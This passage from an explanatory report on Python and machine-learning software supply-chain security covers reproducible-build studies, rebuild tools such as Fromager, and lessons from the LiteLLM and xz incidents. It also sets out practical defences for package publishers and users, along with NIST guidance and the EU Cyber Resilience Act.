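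Registries can close some of the gaps themselves. npm no longer allows Trusted Publishing from workflows triggered by issue comments, because almost anyone can comment on a public project. This rule removes one dangerous configuration for every project, but it doesn't stop a malicious change made with an owner's credential.

Linux distributions go further by taking the build away from the project. Nesbitt describes how Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines, from source code uploaded by a vetted group of packagers. If such a packager had built LiteLLM 1.107.0 from the public tag, the package would have been clean, because the attacker never added the malicious files to the tagged source. An attacker with an owner's token could have added them, and the packager would then have had to notice them. The system also needs a trusted person for every package, which is hard to imagine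 for a registry of PyPI's size.

For a small project, security still depends heavily on the laptop. Suppose Maria moves the builds of `gpulib` to GitHub's machines, adopts Trusted Publishing and deletes her PyPI tokens, but stays logged in to the GitHub CLI on her laptop as the owner. Malware on the laptop can no longer alter the compiler that builds the wheel or upload its own wheel. But it may be able to steal her GitHub token, push a malicious change and start a release. The change would probably appear in the project's history, where her co-maintainer might see it, but the wheel could reach users first. Requiring the co-maintainer's approval for each release would help, as long as Maria's account couldn't be used to turn off that requirement.

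## Can a release be checked by rebuilding it?

Even after Maria moves her builds to GitHub's machines, every user of `gpulib` depends on one build. Someone else can check it by building the same source code on a different machine and comparing the two files. If they match, an attacker who tampered with one build must have made the same change to the other.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the artefact bit by bit. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that an independent party has recreated. If several parties get the same result and the published file differs from it, the difference needs an explanation.

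### Rebuilding one wheel

To check version 1.4 of `gpulib`, an outsider would go through these steps:

1. Find the repository and the exact commit, either from an attestation or by matching the version number to a tag.
2. Set up a machine with the same versions of Python, the compiler, CUDA and the build tools, without copying any of them from Maria's machine.
3. Download the commit and run the build commands.
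4. Compare the new wheel's digest with the one on PyPI. If they match, the check is finished.
5. If they don't, unpack both wheels and find the cause of every difference. A program called diffoscope lists the differences file by file.

The last step takes the most judgement, because harmless differences are common.

| Cause | What differs | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The time stored with each file in the wheel | Set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives build tools one fixed time to use |
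| Paths | Generated files that mention the build folder, such as `/home/maria/gpulib` | Build in a folder with the same name |
| Tool versions | Output from a newer compiler or a newer copy of Cython | Record and install the exact versions |
| File order | The order of the files inside the archive | Sort the files before packing them |

One difference also tends to cause another. Every wheel contains a `RECORD` file that lists the digests of the other files, so a change to any of them changes `RECORD` too.

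### How often Python packages match

In the July 2026 study cited earlier, Dietrich, White and colleagues also measured how often a rebuilt wheel matched the one on PyPI. Rebuilding the releases with Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild took about 24 days on one Apple computer.

Google also runs oss-rebuild as a public service. It rebuilds popular packages and publishes signed provenance for those that match, without any work by their maintainers (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). Google does not issue an attestation if a package contains code that is missing from its public repository.

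| Result | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Wheel produced | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Identical to PyPI's wheel, byte for byte | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Equivalent to PyPI's wheel, by a looser test | 3,588 | 4,374 |
| Equivalent, as a share of all releases attempted | 34% | 42% |

About four in five of the wheels the tools produced differed from the published ones, so a company that investigated every mismatch would soon stop taking them seriously.

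The looser test uses daleq4py, a program that Dietrich and colleagues wrote to filter out harmless differences. It turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as a file's digest or a metadata entry, then applies rules to both lists and compares what remains. One rule ignores the name of the build tool if the tool is well known. Another ignores comments and formatting in Python files, but any other change to the code counts as a difference. The program records which rules it applied, so a reviewer can check how it reached a result. The rules need careful human review because a badly written one could hide an attack.

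Many of the rebuilds failed for mundane reasons. The most common problem for macaron was failing to find the source repository, which caused 42% of its failures. Another 19% occurred because a package needed for the build was missing. Google's tool failed on 343 releases because the spelling of the wheel's name didn't match the one the tool looked for, for example `pygments` instead of `Pygments`. A missing attestation from Google's service is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

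A publisher's attestation can also point to the wrong commit for a rebuild. The attestation for version 1.5.2 of `freezegun`, a testing tool, recorded the commit that started the release workflow. The workflow then made another commit to update the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 instead. Oracle has since fixed this in macaron.

Solarin and colleagues asked in August how many published files an outsider could verify automatically, using only the registry and the public repository it links to. They took the latest release of 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm and the registries for Rust and Ruby. PyPI supplied 9,000 of them, half with attestations. Their program, AVP, rebuilt each package with standard commands and accepted three levels of match:

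- **L1:** the two files are identical, byte for byte.
- **L2:** the files inside are identical, but the archive differs in details such as timestamps or file order.
- **L3:** the only other differences are in listed parts that don't affect how the program runs, such as documentation and package metadata.

They also defined an L4, for files that differ but behave identically, and left it untested because no general method can establish that reliably.

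For PyPI packages without attestations, AVP completed 49.1% of the rebuilds, and 64.6% of those matched at one of the three levels:

0.491 × 0.646 ≈ 32%

That is close to the 34% that Dietrich and colleagues got with macaron, although the samples and tests differ. The rate is probably lower for PyPI as a whole, because the sample left out packages with no public repository. A more patient checker might get a higher rate by working out projects' unusual build commands by hand.

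AVP verified PyPI packages with attestations much more often than those without, but the attestations themselves contributed little. Even without using them, AVP's verification rate was 39.9 percentage points higher for these packages than for the others. Using the attestations added only 3.6 points. Projects that publish attestations probably also maintain their builds better.

Solarin and colleagues then looked for the causes of mismatches in 134 artefacts that had provenance. An AI coding agent did much of this work, testing each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding. Of the 185 causes they identified, 47 were differences in the versions of build tools or dependencies, 38 were changes that a release workflow made to the source, and 28 were files that a workflow generated. Only 18 were timestamps, the best-known cause.

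Solarin and colleagues reran the projects' own workflows for 210 packages from npm and the Rust registry, and only five results improved. Only one changed from a mismatch to an exact match, because its workflow specified a build-tool version that AVP had guessed wrong. They recommend that build services record the tools and settings used during each build and attach that record to the artefact. Registries could first display rebuild results for information, and later let users require a certain level of match before installation.

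### Compiled GPU code and container images

Neither paper shows how well checking by rebuilding would work for the packages that machine learning depends on most. Dietrich and colleagues tested only pure Python packages, so none contained compiled GPU code. Solarin and colleagues included compiled packages but don't report how many were for machine learning or GPUs. They found that PyPI wheels with compiled extensions matched far less often than pure Python ones, because compiled output depends on the compiler, its settings and the platform.

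Rebuilding GPU packages would also take a lot of machine time. The hypothetical project with 60 wheels needed 40 machine-hours for each release, and an independent rebuilder would need another 40.

Container images are harder to reproduce than Python packages, even under easy conditions. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub projects with Dockerfiles and succeeded for 1,123. Building twice with the same tools produced identical images for only 30 of those, or 2.7%. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical, but the remaining 884 still differed. Many of the differences came from logs and caches left in the image, or from instructions that didn't specify package versions.

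In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded in 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 still worked, but none produced an image with the original digest. The original images were still available for 1,116 of them, and every file matched in only four. In half of the images whose packages could be compared, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version. Anyone checking an image by rebuilding it should therefore do so soon after its release, and the publisher has to have pinned its packages.

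### Replacing the publisher's wheel

A company that can't verify a wheel can build and use its own. Red Hat does this for its AI products with Fromager, the open-source tool mentioned at the start.

pip can build packages from source too, but not all the way down. As Red Hat (2026) explains, pip needs the build tool setuptools to build setuptools, and gets around this by downloading a finished copy from PyPI. Fromager builds the tools as well. For `stevedore`, a small library that needs setuptools and a package called pbr, it builds setuptools first, then pbr, then stevedore.

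Fromager can split a rebuild into two stages. In the first, it chooses the package versions, downloads their source code and writes a list of what to build in which order. To learn what each package needs, it has to run code from that package while connected to the internet, so a malicious package could do harm at this stage. A reviewer can then inspect the list and compare it with the previous one. In the second stage, Fromager compiles the saved source code, and on Linux it can cut off the build commands' network access.

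Red Hat says network isolation could have prevented the Ultralytics attack, which it describes as a compromised build step downloading and running outside code. Isolation stops a build from fetching code or sending secrets out. But if malicious code is already in the source archive, Fromager will build it into the wheel, and the code can run later on a machine that is online.

This is a serious limit because Fromager gets most of its source code from sdists on PyPI. Mohanty (2026) calls them "the largest attack surface" in *Release cooldown for version resolution*, a design proposal for Fromager. An attacker with a stolen API token can upload a malicious sdist as easily as a malicious wheel. A company that builds from sdists no longer has to trust the publisher's compiler, but it still has to trust the publisher's account. It also has to trust its own build machines, which become an attractive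 target if they supply every package it uses.

Mohanty's remedy is to make Fromager wait, for instance seven days, before using a new version. LiteLLM's malicious versions from March were gone within hours, so Fromager would have skipped them. But the wait doesn't apply when someone directly requests an exact version, and it wouldn't help against malware that stays undiscovered for months.

Some packages also bypass the build. Fromager's *Customizing parts of the package build process* describes a `pre_built` setting that makes the tool download a finished wheel. Fromager's test mode does the same for any package that fails to build. Red Hat's statement that the chain contains no prebuilt binary is therefore true only if nobody has used these options. The build list marks prebuilt packages, so a company can check whether they were used. For a closed-source library such as cuDNN, outsiders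 have no source code to build from.

The main drawback is that somebody has to maintain settings and patches for packages that don't build cleanly, often separately for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and CPUs. Compiling a large package such as PyTorch may also take up a whole machine. But the company can build PyTorch and its companion libraries against the same version of CUDA, so that they work together. The extra work is reasonable for a company with a platform team, but probably too much for a research group that wants to run one model.

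Smaller organisations can get rebuilt packages from a vendor, but they then have to trust the vendor. Red Hat (2026) says that it builds every wheel in its Trusted Libraries from source and signs a SLSA attestation for each one, and it tells readers not to trust even Red Hat without such proof. The attestation is useful, but Red Hat's own system produces it, so it isn't an independent check on Red Hat.

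Chainguard says its customers avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions in March because it found no public source code for them and so didn't rebuild them. This is plausible, since LiteLLM said that installations from its GitHub repository were safe. Chainguard's promise that its software "matches its source code bit-for-bit" can't be literally true of compiled code, which is a translation of the source. A rebuild can show at most that two compiled copies match. Chainguard's rebuilt collection includes GPU packages for particular CUDA versions but doesn't cover all of PyPI.

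### What a matching rebuild can miss

Suppose `gpulib` has become fully reproducible, and a university and a company each rebuild every release from the tagged commit. An attacker takes over the co-maintainer's GitHub account and commits a routine that steals login keys. Maria doesn't notice and publishes version 1.5. Both rebuilders get a wheel with the same digest as hers. The match correctly shows that the published wheel came from that commit, but everyone who installs it still gets the malware.

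Now suppose the commit is clean, but a compromised program in Maria's release job adds a start-up file to the wheel just before the upload. The university and the company rebuild the wheel and get the same digest, but PyPI lists a different one. When they unpack the wheels, they find that PyPI's has one extra file, which runs code and has no source in the repository. Different timestamps or compiler versions would not explain that file. The extra files in LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have stood out in the same way.

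The choice of source code matters too, as the table shows.

| Where the attacker puts the malicious code | Rebuild from the commit | Rebuild from the sdist |
|---|---|---|
| In a commit | Matches | Matches |
| In the wheel, during the build | Differs | Differs |
| In the sdist and the wheel, but in no commit | Differs | Matches |
| In a compiler that all the builders use | Matches | Matches |

A 2024 attack on xz, a compression program that many Linux systems use, depended on a difference between the project's public repository and the source archive it released. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that a malicious maintainer hid parts of a back door in the repository, disguised as test files. The instructions that activated them were only in the archive, which the maintainer had prepared and signed. Linux distributions built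 xz from that archive and so compiled the back door themselves.

Malka proposes building xz once from the release archive and once from GitHub's snapshot of the repository, then comparing the resulting programs. Comparing the source files would raise too many false alarms, because maintainers often have legitimate reasons to add manuals and other generated files to an archive. Those additions shouldn't change the resulting program, and xz is reproducible, so a difference between the two programs would have been suspicious. The same method would work for a Python package if its wheel were reproducible from both the sdist and the commit.

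Over three years, the attacker had won the trust of xz's maintainer, gained permission to change the repository and inserted the back door piece by piece. If the activating instructions had also been in the repository, both builds would have contained the back door and matched.

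## What can publishers and users do now?

Few precautions would stop an attacker as patient as the one behind xz, but most of the other attackers relied on a forgotten token, a program that could read more secrets than it needed, or a user who installed the newest version automatically. Publishers and users can fix many of these weaknesses with little effort.

### If a maintainer has to build on a workstation

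Suppose Maria compiles `gpulib` on her own hardware because the build times out on the free hosted machines. She can build inside a container or virtual machine that she creates for one release and then deletes. She starts from a base image chosen by digest and copies in the tagged commit instead of her working folder. This keeps out uncommitted edits and leftovers such as the cached bytecode that exposed Durbin's token. After the initial setup, this adds only some download time to each release. But if malware already controls the laptop, it can alter files inside any container running there.

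A second computer that Maria uses only for builds is safer. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, suggests dedicated machines for development work and separate ones for everything else. Maria's build computer needs a fast processor and plenty of memory, but no GPU, because she can test the wheel on her laptop. She computes the wheel's digest on the build computer and writes it down, uploads the wheel from the laptop, then uses her phone to compare PyPI's digest with her note. If malware on the laptop swapped the wheel, the digests won't match. She has to pay for the second computer and use it for nothing else, and a malicious build tool installed on it could still alter the wheel.

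Maria can protect her accounts by logging in with a hardware security key, a small device whose private key nobody can copy. This protects her against stolen passwords and most fake login pages. She needs two devices in case she loses one. But an API token works without the device, so she should upload with a copy of the token that expires after an hour and works only for `gpulib`. Malware active during that hour could still use it.

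She can also post each wheel's digest on a website that a thief can't edit with her PyPI token. A wheel uploaded by the thief would have no matching entry. This takes minutes, but it helps only users who compare the digests, and it doesn't reveal tampering that happened before she computed them.

A rebuild by her co-maintainer, using a separately obtained compiler, could reveal that kind of tampering. Rebuilding all 60 wheels of the invented project would take 40 machine-hours, but the co-maintainer could rebuild five at random before each upload:

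5 × 40 minutes = 200 minutes

5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%

If an altered compiler adds malicious code to every wheel, comparing any of the five sampled wheels will reveal it. But if an attacker alters just one wheel, the sample has only an 8% chance of including it. The comparison also requires a reproducible build, which could take Maria weeks to achieve for GPU code.

If she has time for only two of these measures, the disposable environment and the one-hour token seem the most worthwhile, since leftover files and stolen tokens have both caused incidents. She should also say in the release notes that she compiled the wheels herself. If she uploads them through a small GitHub job to get attestations, PyPI will show "full provenance", and users may assume that GitHub compiled them.

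### Moving to a hosted build

A project that moves to a hosted service should build and publish in separate jobs. The build job runs compilers and tests, mostly other people's code, so it should hold no publishing credentials. The publishing job should start on a fresh machine, only upload the finished wheels, and be the only job that can request a credential from PyPI. With this arrangement, the compromised Trivy scanner would have found no PyPI token at LiteLLM.

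Dholakia and Jaffer's *April Townhall Updates* describes how LiteLLM began moving the stages of its pipeline into isolated environments with fewer secrets after that attack. The work is mainly rewriting the workflow and moving large files between machines. A compromised tool in the build job can still alter the wheel before the publishing job receives it. Publishers can reduce that risk by pinning every tool to an exact commit and by keeping the release job away from caches that outsiders' jobs can write to. Such a cache was the weakness at Ultralytics.

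A project can require a second maintainer to approve each release before the publishing job runs. The October attack on LiteLLM got past this rule because the attacker had both people's credentials. Releases have to wait for the second person, and a sole maintainer can't use this measure. An approver who checks only the version number and the commit may approve an altered wheel. An owner can usually switch the rule off, so the project should alert every maintainer whenever someone changes it.

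No automated job or server should hold an owner's credential. GitHub gives each job a temporary token limited to the job's own repository, which is enough for most releases. Owners can keep a separate account for administration and log in to it only when they need it. This is inconvenient. An attacker who steals an ordinary maintainer's token could also still push a malicious change, which a reviewer would then have to catch.

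Every maintainer should delete their old upload tokens as soon as Trusted Publishing works, because attackers used an old token at Ultralytics and probably at Mistral. Removing people who no longer publish should also cut off any tokens they have forgotten. If GitHub is down during an emergency, a maintainer can create a new token and delete it afterwards.

After a leak, somebody should try the old key to confirm that it no longer works. This test takes a minute and would have shown that LiteLLM's master key had not been revoked. It can't undo anything an attacker has already done.

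### Installing other people's releases

An organisation that installs packages and images can choose which ones it accepts and limit what the software can access, even though it can't control how publishers build them.

| Measure | Would have helped against | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock versions and digests | Automatic upgrades to the malicious LiteLLM versions | A malicious version that someone adds to the lock file | Someone has to review updates |
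| Wait seven days before using a new version | `torchtriton` and the 2026 releases from LiteLLM, Telnyx, Mistral and Microsoft | Malware that stays hidden for longer | Slower security fixes |
| Install only from an internal mirror | `torchtriton` | A bad release that the mirror has already copied | Storage and staff time |
| Refuse images without the expected signer | An image pushed with a stolen registry password | LiteLLM in October, when the official pipeline signed the malware | Genuine images that arrive unsigned |
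| Limit network access and credentials | Malware that sends stolen passwords to an attacker | Theft of credentials that the program itself needs | Separate settings for each program |

Of the five measures, delaying installation of new versions may give the most protection for the effort. The malicious PyPI releases of LiteLLM, Telnyx, Mistral and Microsoft packages were all gone within about four hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. The delay works partly because other people install or scan new versions sooner.

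The delay also holds back fixes for security flaws, and Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attackers now exploit some flaws within hours of a fix. It recommends combining a delay with regular audits, which compare installed versions with lists of known flaws. A person can then let an urgent fix through early, but needs to be careful because an attacker can also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

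An internal mirror is a company's own server with copies of approved packages. It need not be very large. The 28 wheels of torch 2.15.0 take up 9.0 GB, but a company with one kind of server may need only one of them:

9.0 GB ÷ 28 ≈ 0.32 GB

The company also has to block direct installation from PyPI, or it remains exposed to the kind of attack that used `torchtriton`. When PyPI removes a malicious release, somebody must delete it from the mirror as well.

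The software that starts containers can refuse any image whose signer isn't on an approved list. For LiteLLM's December images, the list would contain the release workflow listed on Releasebot. This rule can also block genuine releases. LiteLLM published one variant of its 1.86.0 image unsigned, so users who required a signature had to wait for the next version.

Many publishers don't sign their images. An organisation can examine an unsigned image and then sign its digest under its own identity, so that the rule accepts it. This signature means only that somebody inside the organisation approved the image, and that person may have missed something.

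Developers can also check whether a program needs a package at all. LiteLLM was unaffected by the malicious `mistralai` release in May because it contacts Mistral's servers directly instead of using that package. AI coding agents can add unnecessary packages, including malicious ones and ones whose names they made up, so Real Python advises developers to require approval before an agent installs anything. Developers then have to answer more prompts and may still approve a bad package.

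### Deciding whether to run a colleague's image

Lena, an engineer at a fictional company, built a GPU image on her laptop that runs a language model faster than her team's current image, and pushed it to Docker Hub as `lena/fastserve:latest`. The team wants to use it on a server that handles customers' documents. They trust Lena but don't know whether her laptop is secure or exactly what went into the image.

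The team first asks Lena for the digest that `docker push` printed and compares it with the one `latest` points to now. A different digest would mean that someone had pushed another image since, and the team would refuse to run it until Lena explained why. The digests match, so from then on everyone uses the digest instead of the tag.

Lena then sends her Dockerfile. It starts from a public PyTorch image, installs 180 packages from PyPI without fixed versions, and copies in a wheel she compiled from her modified version of FlashAttention. Most of that version's source is in the company's repository, but she never committed two of her edits.

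An engineer unpacks the image on a spare machine without starting it, because a malicious `.pth` file would run as soon as Python started. The engineer compares the package versions with lists of known malicious releases, searches for stored credentials and reads every `.pth` file. The only `.pth` file is identical to the copy in the official setuptools package. The engineer also finds a Hugging Face token that Lena left in a settings file, and she revokes it. The inspection takes an afternoon and reveals very little about the compiled wheel.

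| What the team knows | Decision |
|---|---|
| The digest has changed without explanation, or the image contains known malware | Refuse it and examine Lena's laptop |
| Source code is missing, and the image would handle private data | Refuse it for that use |
| The inspection found no malware, and a test with public data is enough | Isolate it |
| The source is complete, and the team needs the image regularly | Rebuild it |
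| The company has built and signed the image from reviewed source | Run it |

The team wants to know whether the image is faster before spending more time on it, so they test it on a GPU machine with no network connection, no company credentials and only public sample texts. They erase the machine afterwards. A container on a shared server would protect them less, because it shares the server's operating system kernel and GPU driver, and malware might escape through a flaw in either.

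The team also compares the model's answers with those it gives when using PyTorch's ordinary attention code. The answers should agree, apart from small rounding differences. A mismatch could reveal a bug or tampering in Lena's GPU code, but malicious code might behave normally on the test inputs.

The image proves faster, so the team rebuilds it for the customer server. Lena commits her two edits, a colleague reviews them, and they lock the 180 packages to exact versions and digests. The company's hosted build service then compiles the wheel, builds the image and signs it. If the wheel takes 40 minutes on GitHub's 64-core machine, compiling it costs:

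40 × $0.162 = $6.48

The engineers' time will cost far more. The new image's digest won't match Lena's, which doesn't matter because the team is replacing her image, not verifying it. The 180 packages from PyPI still come from outside the company, so the server should also have limited network access. If Lena had lost her edits and couldn't recreate them, the team should have refused to use the image with customers' documents, however fast it was.

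### Google's company-wide rule

Google enforces a stricter version of this process automatically. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Binary Authorization for Borg, which controls what can run on Borg, the system that manages programs in Google's data centres. Google introduced it to stop a dishonest employee, or an attacker who had taken over an employee's workstation, from single-handedly changing production software.

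The policies require that several people have reviewed and approved the code, that an approved build system produced the program, and that tamper-evident provenance identifies all the source code. They also prevent anyone from changing a job's settings alone. An image like Lena's would fail because it came from a laptop, even if nothing was wrong with it.

Google could do this because it controls its code repository, build service and data centres. It introduced the rules in small steps and made its build service sign provenance by default, so most teams didn't have to change how they worked. A smaller company could copy the gradual approach by spending a few months logging images that break a rule before it starts refusing them.

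The system was less complete for AI models. In April 2024, Google was still adopting signed provenance that ties each model to the account that trained it. This would let Google detect an insider who secretly replaced a model's weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that the higher SLSA levels are hard to reach for models because training takes a long time and is difficult to isolate from other systems. Google was exploring whether it could reconstruct the missing information from its data access logs.

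It is unclear whether Google now requires signed provenance for every model it runs. Some of the public work Google described in 2024 has since appeared, including SLSA's Source Track.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework recommends practices for any organisation that writes software. According to NIST's web page of the same name, last updated in April 2026, version 1.1 is the final version and none of the framework's examples are required. The December 2025 draft of version 1.2 was open for comment until 30 January 2026.

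The draft recommends securing the computers of developers, testers and builders, for example by monitoring them continuously and requiring a second proof of identity for access. It also recommends separating the build environment from other environments and limiting people's direct access to build services. If a company can't confirm where a compiled file came from, Booth and colleagues suggest checking the source code and building from it, as Lena's team did.

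NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adapts version 1.1 for AI developers, but adds nothing to that version's advice on securing developers' computers. It suggests that organisations consider allowing model development only in approved environments. It gives high priority to checking the integrity and provenance of models and other AI components before use, but puts recording the versions of compilers and build tools under a low-priority task. That seems a mistake, given how much such details mattered when Liu and Tsai tried to recreate quantised models.

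CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, worked with the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish guidance for developers that is also voluntary. According to Executive Gov, the suggested practices include hardening the build environment and verifying components from other suppliers.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NZ), the NSA and other countries' agencies, recommends that organisations verify their suppliers' software and test outside data on isolated machines before using it.

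### What the law requires

US federal agencies used to need a signed statement from a software producer, attesting to its own practices on a standard form, before they could use certain products (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, ended that requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calling the old process "unproven and burdensome".

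Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and write their own security policies. They may ask for the old form, or add a contract term requiring a list of a product's components on request. Publishers therefore have no direct duty under the memorandum, but they may have one under a contract with an agency.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), in force since 10 December 2024, places duties on manufacturers of software and hardware sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, under the text adopted in 2024, they must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A malicious release from a manufacturer's own pipeline would probably count as a severe incident.

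Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess their products' security risks, fix flaws during a support period and keep a list of components. A manufacturer that builds a release on a laptop would have to consider the risk of doing so, but the act doesn't prohibit the practice or require a hosted service.

Open-source software falls under the act only if somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Maria gives `gpulib` away and earns nothing from it, so she has no duties under the act. If she offered a paid edition, she could count as a manufacturer. The act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that provide lasting support for open-source projects intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't be fined under the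 act.

A company that includes `gpulib` in a commercial product will have to exercise due diligence over it, even though Maria is exempt. The company may ask her how she built the wheel, but the act doesn't require her to answer. If she can't or won't answer, the company could rebuild the wheel itself or choose another library.
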